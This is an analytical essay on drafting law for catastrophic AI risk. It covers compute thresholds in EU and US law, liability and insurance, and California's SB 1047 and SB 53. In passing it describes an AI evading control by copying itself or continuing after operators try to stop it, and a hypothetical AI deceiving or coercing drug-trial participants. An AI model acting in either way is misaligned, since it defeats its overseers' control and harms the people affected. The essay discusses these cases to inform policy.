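# Writing Binding Law for Catastrophic and Long-Run AI Outcomes

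## What a binding rule needs and why catastrophic outcomes are hard to write into one

The European Union, California and New York have each enacted a law meant to prevent catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI), such as mass deaths from a weapon that an AI system helped to design, or AI systems slipping out of human control. The duties in these laws mostly depend on quantities and test results that a company can establish while it is still building a system. The laws seldom forbid the catastrophe itself.

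An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. In a training run, which often lasts weeks or months, computers adjust those numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run. Before releasing a model, a developer can check whether training it took more than 10^26 operations. But nobody can confirm that humanity has lost control of its future until it has happened, when a law against it would be of little use. Much of the drafting in this field therefore involves looking for something countable that can stand in for the catastrophic outcome.

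### The parts of a binding rule

A rule that a court can apply has five parts: a person whom it binds, an act that it requires or forbids, evidence that would show whether the act took place, someone with authority to decide, and a sanction. A speed limit, for example, binds drivers, forbids driving faster than fifty-five miles an hour, relies on a radar reading, leaves the decision to a police officer and then perhaps a judge, and punishes violations with a fine. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, used this example to show how little discretion such a rule leaves the officer. She determines how fast the car was going and writes the citation, but has no say in what speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers deserve to be let off.

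The sentence "no one may cause humanity to lose control of its future" leaves unclear whom it binds, because dozens of developers, their customers and several governments might each contribute to that outcome. It describes a result but no act, so a developer deciding whether to start a training run next week could not tell whether that run is forbidden. The evidence would be available only when the harm occurred or afterwards. The last two parts, a court and a sanction, require institutions that the outcome may have destroyed. A drafter can fix each of these defects only by writing about something narrower than the outcome.

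### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "fifty-five miles an hour", from standards, such as "drive safely". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. He treats detail as a separate question, since either kind of law can be simple or complex. In AI law, a threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, and a duty to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm is a standard.

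Kaplow argues that where people can cheaply find out how a law applies to what they are planning, their conduct is more likely to follow a rule already on the books than a standard that gets its content later. For ordinary accidents, a standard becomes less vague as courts decide cases, and drivers and surgeons learn what reasonable care means in practice. Catastrophes don't produce a similar series of cases. An AI developer would find no judgment about an earlier AI catastrophe to show what reasonable care requires, and the first such judgment might come too late to guide anyone.

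Rules have their own drawback, which is that they don't always serve their purpose. Schauer describes a rule as an "entrenched" generalization. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. It is over-inclusive because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it admits some reckless adults. Entrenchment means that officials apply the age limit even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. If they could set it aside whenever it gave a bad result, it would be a rule of thumb, and they would again have to judge who is responsible enough to drive. Schauer treats entrenchment as a matter of degree, with most legal systems somewhere between these two extremes.

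A proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the danger it is meant to prevent. Every proxy covers some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones. A compute threshold, for example, covers a very large model with no dangerous skill and misses a smaller one that could help to make a pathogen. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "imperfect proxies" for this reason in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested in 2024. They point out that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold sets a sharp cutoff based on whatever can be measured.

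A rule that covers too much is easier for a court to correct than one that covers too little. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest liberty for an official to take. Reading the sign to exclude bears and pigs seems a larger one, because it extends the official's power to cases that whoever wrote the rule never mentioned. He adds that this impression depends on one's view of official power, but courts do tend to be wary of stretching a prohibition. For catastrophic risk, the more harmful mistake is to leave a dangerous model outside the law, and judges are less free to correct that one. Schauer also notes that a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when drafted can still meet a case that no one then could have imagined, and in AI such cases arise every few months.

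Drafters can make it easier to choose between a broad and a specific requirement by splitting the choice between institutions. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses separately how specific a requirement should be in legislation, in regulation and in voluntary standards. A statute might state a broad duty and leave the numerical threshold to a regulator, who can change it faster than a legislature can. But the developer then has to look in several places to learn what the law requires, and the regulator makes much of the real decision.

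### Why penalties after the fact cannot carry the load

The law could avoid proxies by letting developers build what they like and making them pay for the harm they cause, so that the harm itself is the trigger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for moving in this direction because some harms emerge only once people use a system in the real world, so no list of risks drawn up in advance can anticipate them, and the law needs ways to respond afterwards.

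The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and advance regulation. The first is whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk. AI developers usually know more, which favours liability. The second is administrative cost. The third and fourth are the chance that the party at fault could not pay for the harm and the chance that it would never be sued. For catastrophes, both weigh heavily in favour of regulation.

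Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court might order it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with only $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way. He also gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In his model, a party chooses a level of care that costs *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. Society is best off when the party minimises *x + p(x)L*, where *L* is the loss. A risk-neutral party that must pay for any harm it causes, but owns only *y*, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of the loss that exceeds *y*.

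An invented example shows how wide that gap can be. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safety measure costing $100 million would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. This would lower the expected damage by $500 million, five times what the measure costs. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $50 million to $25 million. A firm that considered only its own finances would skip the measure, because it would be spending $100 million to save $25 million.

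The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because taking due care removes the liability entirely. With the same figures, a firm would need $200 billion in assets before the measure paid for itself under strict liability and $100 billion under negligence, so the developer with $50 billion would skip it in either case.

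Insurance only partly closes the gap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, estimated that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Based on finances in mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid that amount, but several start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. He considered the race for market share and founders' overconfidence bigger problems than companies' inability to pay. He doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if forced to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. He may well be right about losses of $20 billion, but the loss in the example above is fifty times larger, and Trout himself describes existential risks as commercially uninsurable.

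A legislature could also require developers to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that minimum asset requirements may shut out firms with few assets, and that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe how careful the insured firm is.

Some disasters are too large for damages to compensate. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes "practically non-compensable" harms, for which no one could bring a suit or collect on a judgment. These include human extinction and a disruption severe enough to stop the courts from working. He also includes an accident that kills a million people, because no defendant or insurer could pay the award.

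Weil (2024) nonetheless wants liability at the centre of AI law, and his proposal is the most developed answer to the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he proposes that courts award punitive damages in near misses, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that did not happen. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

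Weil lists most of the considerable obstacles. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they disfavor awards that are a high multiple of the actual loss; here the multiple is two hundred. A jury would also have to settle on the 0.2 per cent figure. Weil fairly replies that a regulator must make the same kind of estimate, earlier and with less information. But he concedes that the scheme works badly if warning shots are unlikely, since a developer confident of having no small accidents would never pay for the risk of a large one. He also wants insurance requirements that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and his February 2026 talk at Harvard defended the same combination, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026). Someone would have to measure those capabilities before the model went into use, so a scheme built around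 liability still needs a rule with a trigger that officials can observe in advance. Similarly, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that either tool used alone falls short and that using both is generally better.

### Three kinds of outcome

"Catastrophe" covers outcomes that pose quite different problems for a drafter. The most familiar is a sudden disaster that kills people, such as an epidemic that terrorists started with a model's help. It has a date, a place and victims, all of which courts have long experience of proving. Several US states accordingly define catastrophic risk by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. But deaths and damage can be counted only after a disaster, so the law has to regulate the risk of one, and somebody has to judge that risk beforehand.

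A loss of control may injure no one at first, as when a model copies itself onto computers its developer does not run, or continues a task after its operators have tried to stop it. A statute triggered by a number of deaths would not apply, and no one would have an injury to sue over. Computer logs may provide good evidence of what happened, and there may be time to act on it. But the drafter lacks a definition that separates the start of a loss of control from an ordinary bug, since ordinary software also does things its operators did not intend.

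The hardest outcome to legislate for is a slow or permanent change that contains no identifiable event. People and institutions might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each step lawful and perhaps welcome, until human choices no longer had much effect. The literature calls this gradual disempowerment. Liability fails here before the question of money arises. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI feels the pressure and hurries, and a system OpenAI releases then does harm. Weil says no court would hold Meta responsible. The causal chain behind a change spread over a whole economy would be far longer. Permanence adds another difficulty, because people may discover that a change is irreversible only when they try to reverse it.

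### Three instruments and four tests

Drafters have relied on three main instruments. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a law can require developers to run evaluations and act on the results. A red line is a capability, behaviour or use that a law or policy forbids, or that forces a halt. Red lines come closest to naming the feared outcome, but establishing that someone has crossed one usually requires one of the other instruments.

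Bommasani and colleagues set out criteria for a workable threshold. Slightly regrouped, these criteria become four questions to ask about any of these instruments.

1. Can anyone observe the trigger before the harm? Developers can estimate training compute before they start, but they learn evaluation results only once a model exists and its effects on the public only after release. A duty about how to train a model cannot depend on a fact that appears after training.
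2. Can it be proved? People have to agree on how to measure the quantity, and someone other than the developer has to be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they fell within its scope, and most of them apparently decided that they did not.
3. Does it track the danger? A law against misuse of a capability fits best with a test of that capability. Training compute is a looser fit, since it reveals nothing about who will use the model or for what, and Bommasani and colleagues would use it at most as a first filter.
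4. Does it stay valid as the technology changes? Developers learn to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed number drifts away from the models it was meant to cover. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to provide a way of changing the number, and also a way of replacing the quantity altogether.

A metric that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. Training compute is what developers know earliest, but it is a poor guide to risk. The law is meant to address a model's effects on the public, but these can be measured only once people are already living with them.

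## Regulating by training compute in the EU and the United States

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, notes that the order's drafters intended these numbers to be temporary, pending consultation and revision.

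The order also required providers to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Running at 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models. Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical speed, so the hardware threshold identified facilities that could produce a covered model within weeks.

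President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York kept its threshold of 10^26 operations in their frontier AI laws. Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill of July 2026, also uses it. The Treasury Department had meanwhile set lower thresholds in a rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies. That rule prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if trained mainly on biological data, and requires notice of others above 10^23.

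### The European presumption

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 total training operations, and applies it more flexibly. *Article 51*, which the European Commission publishes online, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model above the threshold has these capabilities, but the provider may try to rebut that presumption.

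The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the provider may submit a substantiated argument that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, and the provider takes on extra duties to evaluate it and reduce its risks.

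The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, but it must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of training compute. These overlap heavily because model size and the amount of data largely determine training compute. The later criteria that concern what the model can do and how widely people use it could justify designating a small but dangerous model. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

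American drafters included neither of these routes. In California's law and in the FRONTIER Act, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations and not otherwise, whatever its developer or a regulator could show about it. In Schauer's terms, the American threshold is more entrenched than the EU's, since nobody can make an exception for a model it misclassifies. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also complain that neither side has explained why it chose its number over the other's.

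### Working out a model's compute

For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *D* is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

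Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25*

The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of California's, so EU law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California law does not class it as a frontier model.

A developer chooses *N* and *D* before training starts, so it can tell in advance which laws will apply. Its design choices also affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, and *N* counts only those. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active at a time, would take about 9.4 × 10^24 operations to train on the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B. It would fall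 just under the European threshold despite having more than twice as many parameters as Llama.

Outsiders have a much harder time determining how much compute a model used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, often has to infer it from a model's test scores because the developer has published too little. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It listed 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 operations but might have exceeded that threshold. Regulators would do better only if developers told them the truth, since, as Ansari points out, no government has an independent technical means of checking companies' figures.

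### How a fixed number ages

How quickly a threshold drifts depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a result that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / *g^t* after *t* years. It reaches 10^25 when *g^t* = 10, which gives

*t = log 10 / log g*

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth in about 2.1 years. With a sixfold improvement, it takes about 1.3 years. Companies outside the American law could then produce a capability that previously only a covered developer could. The European threshold of 10^25 operations has the same problem. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. At the threefold rate, another developer could match it with 10^25 operations about eight months later.

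The threshold also becomes outdated in the opposite direction, because developers use what they save, and more, to train larger models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite a four- to fivefold annual increase in the compute used to train frontier models, and they forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They began with the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that, then divided this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Because several of these inputs are uncertain, they ran the forecast a thousand times with different values. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative counts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

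| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The early forecasts look about right. Epoch had counted 24 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, against a forecast of 23, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data. By mid-2025 Epoch's list had 33, compared with a forecast of 45 for December. Only two of the models with numerical estimates were above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch marked the Claude figure as speculative. The list ends in mid-2025, so it can't be used to check the forecasts for 2026, when the two thresholds should begin to separate a small group of companies from a large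 one.

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives some support. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to the 24 in the table. For 2030 it projects 235, with 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. But both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. The database includes only notable models and treats later versions built on the same training run as one model, so a regulator who counted each version separately would count more models.

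Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the technology. If the law covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which a regulator could staff for. But a model that could help make a pathogen would drop out of the law simply because a competitor had trained something more than ten times larger. Kumar and Manning say that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the distance to the frontier. A single threshold cannot serve for both. For a known danger such as help with a weapon, the absolute amount seems the better guide, and the threshold ought to fall as efficiency improves. For dangers that nobody has seen yet, the newest and largest models are the ones to watch, and the threshold ought to rise.

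### What the count leaves out

**Inference.** An operator can make a model considerably more capable without further training by spending more computation on each answer, known as inference-time compute. The model can reason for longer, or try many times and keep the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the European rule, the revoked American order and British practice, and found no duty in any of them that attaches to inference. He suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but more inference can make up for less training. Adding inference to the legal count would be awkward because the total depends on what customers do after release. Developers would lose the certainty that made training compute attractive as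 a legal threshold.

**Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", giving the student some of the teacher's skill with much less computation. Suppose that Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of training text for a student with 8 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.8 × 10^22 operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23. Even if the law counts both, the total is less than a tenth of the European threshold, because it excludes the much larger training run that gave the teacher its skill. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, New York's RAISE Act, before legislators amended it in 2026, applied to models distilled from a covered model, while California's law did not address distillation.

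Most developers take an existing model, often one whose parameters anybody can download, and train it further. According to Ansari's summary, Pistillo and Villalobos list three ways to reach frontier capability below a compute threshold by building on earlier work: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing components of existing models, and enlarging a trained model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". This closes the gap but may cover too many developers. On a literal reading, a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a downloaded model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has a frontier model of its own. The start-up would still be exempt from most of the bill's duties, which fall on companies with large revenues and budgets.

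**Reinforcement learning.** In this stage of training, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts, many of which the developer discards. The formula above covers a model learning from a fixed body of text. A developer that counted only the adjustments would report a lower total than one that counted every attempt. The FRONTIER Act explicitly includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether to count every attempt. Article 51 refers only to the "cumulative" computation used for training and leaves how to count it to other documents.

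These gaps matter more now that training compute is a weaker guide to capability at the frontier. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier and was weaker on most tasks. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in late 2025, was covered in Europe but was not a frontier model under the American definitions. But the GPT-4.5 figure is one of Epoch's low-precision estimates, and only OpenAI knows the true number. If it is twice as high, GPT-4.5 was above the American threshold.

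### A first filter or a measure of danger

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose argument Kumar and Manning summarise, regard compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than data or algorithms. Matteo Pistillo and co-authors likewise want capability evaluations and monitoring after release to accompany any threshold. On this view, models above the threshold must be tested, and what happens next depends on the results.

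Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the most practical case for compute thresholds. It was published the month after Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, partly because small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The article argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would cost start-ups a great deal and mostly confirm that harmless models are harmless. A compute threshold would exempt everyone except a few rich companies, which can afford the tests. When the article was written, the largest models were also plainly the most capable, but it acknowledged that reasoning models might weaken this pattern.

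Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds. In Ansari's account, she called them shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk changes, risk does not rise steadily with compute, and thresholds do not account for what people do with a model after training. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a threshold might lead some developers to stop training just below it and release a less reliable model than they could have made. Others might choose a design because it needs fewer operations, even though lawmakers did not intend to favour it.

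The filter argument works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since testing a harmless model only costs its developer some money. It is much weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model that the filter misses may never be tested. California's legislators conceded in the text of their law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. The EU can at least use Annex XIII for such a model, if the Commission learns about it in time.

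### Who may change the number

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, so the clause for updating it matters about as much as the number. Article 51 gives the European Commission power to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act. The Commission is required to use this power, since it "shall" act "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. It may also add benchmarks and other indicators. Nothing in the clause prevents the Commission from raising or lowering the threshold.

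The Commission had not used this power for the compute line by the summer of 2026. In February its priorities for the year included a review of the line but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The EU then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text of 27 July keeps the line at 10^25. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. On Kumar and Manning's medians, that would cut the number of models above the line at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. It would also remove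 the presumption of systemic risk from any model between the two lines that turned out to be dangerous.

California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still reflects technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. Changing the definition would still require the legislature to amend the statute.

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, and would require the official to consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. The bill contains no power to lower the threshold. Yet the same section would require the official to set it at the level best calculated to include the models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and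 hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers can do with 10^25 operations in 2029 what took 10^26 in 2027, the official would have a duty to account for the change, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

Allowing the agency only to raise the threshold protects developers from an agency that wants to extend its own reach, and it keeps the office from being overwhelmed by the dozens of models that both forecasts predict. But the agency could not lower a threshold that is too high, and that mistake is harder to correct than a threshold that is too low. Any increase would also take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication, which gives companies reasonable notice but is a long time in AI.

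### Triggers other than compute

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed regulating companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development. Auditors already check company spending. It does not fall when a company learns to train more efficiently, and it includes money spent on reinforcement learning, distillation and experiments that never become a product. The duties could then apply to how the company manages its work as a whole, and companies would gain less by keeping one training run under a limit. A spending test, like a compute test, would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps on top of a model that a large company has released.

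The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. But a company must also have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The financial test therefore narrows the law and does not extend it to capable models trained with less compute. To follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the law would have to apply the company test without the compute threshold.

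President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no figure for compute or spending. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may ask whether a model they are building would be covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

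This trigger is a better guide to danger than an operation count because it is based on what a model can do, and officials can revise it without a new law. But it covers only hacking, so a model with an alarming grasp of virology and ordinary hacking skills would not qualify. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer planning a training run cannot work out whether its model will qualify and has to ask the NSA. For now little depends on the answer, since participation is voluntary, a developer that never asks faces no penalty under the order, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release.

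## Defining catastrophe by deaths and dollars in California, New York and Illinois

A developer can use a compute threshold to determine whether a law applies to its model, but not what harm it has to prevent. California, New York and Illinois define that harm by a number of casualties and a dollar amount. Their legislators settled on those figures between 2024 and 2026, and gave up most of the duties originally attached to them in the process.

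### SB 1047 and its duty of reasonable care

California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, as well as expensively fine-tuned versions of them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
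- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

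The bill leaves "mass casualties" undefined, so a court would have had to decide whether thirty deaths were enough. In Kaplow's terms, the $500 million threshold is a rule, and much of the rest of the definition is closer to a standard.

The bill would have required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have forbidden both release and use.

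To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how its precautions compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. The comparison with competitors would have given developers some guidance before any court had decided a case, though it would have helped less if the whole industry was careless.

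The state's Attorney General could have sued before a catastrophe occurred, since the penalties also applied to violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could have cost up to 10 per cent of the market price of the computing power used in training, and a later one up to 30 per cent. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. Courts could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages. The bill addressed part of the judgment-proof problem by letting courts disregard corporate structures that developers had set up to escape liability.

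### The objections and the veto

Fortune (2024) reported "vocal pushback from Silicon Valley" in the days before the vote. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models, and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that Congress had failed to act. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he also called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments large AI companies had already made. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment and doesn't normally risk punitive damages for breaking one. The bill would have changed both, which helps to explain why companies that had made the commitments still opposed it.

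Critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised a more difficult objection about models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that developers would stop publishing such models if they were liable for what others did with them, and that no developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener's side could reply that the shutdown provision covered only copies the developer controlled. The critics had a stronger case on liability, because the ban on release also applied if a modified copy of the model posed an unreasonable risk. A company publishing its weights would therefore have had to consider how others might modify the model. Whether that is a defect depends on how dangerous the model is, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

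The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He warned in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. He added that regulation should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

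Newsom's point about small models supports a broader law, yet the law he signed a year later uses the same compute threshold. His point about high-risk settings fits AI that screens job applicants or patients, but not the case of a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, because the terrorist can get that help from an ordinary chatbot.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Wiener to put the report's findings into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law.

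SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold, published safety document, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing a dangerous model, the shutdown requirement, the annual outside audit and damages. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The developer's central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". According to the legislative digest that CalMatters publishes, the framework describes how the developer approaches matters such as incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice. It must also explain how the developer decides that a capability has become dangerous, how it will respond, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The developer also publishes a report with each new frontier model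 and sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

No provision sets a level of acceptable risk. Suppose one company's framework allows it to release a model if its staff put the chance of a catastrophe below 5 per cent. If they estimate 4 per cent, and the company releases the model and publishes the estimate, it has complied with the law. A competitor sets its limit at 0.1 per cent, estimates 0.2 per cent and releases its model anyway. The competitor has broken the law, although its model is twenty times safer by these estimates. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise little and word its promises loosely.

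The main counterweight is publicity, since journalists, investors and customers can read the 5 per cent figure. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the similar Illinois statute to securities law, under which the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. But people who catch an engineered disease could not decline the risk the way an investor can decline to buy shares after reading a worrying prospectus, and they may never have used the model.

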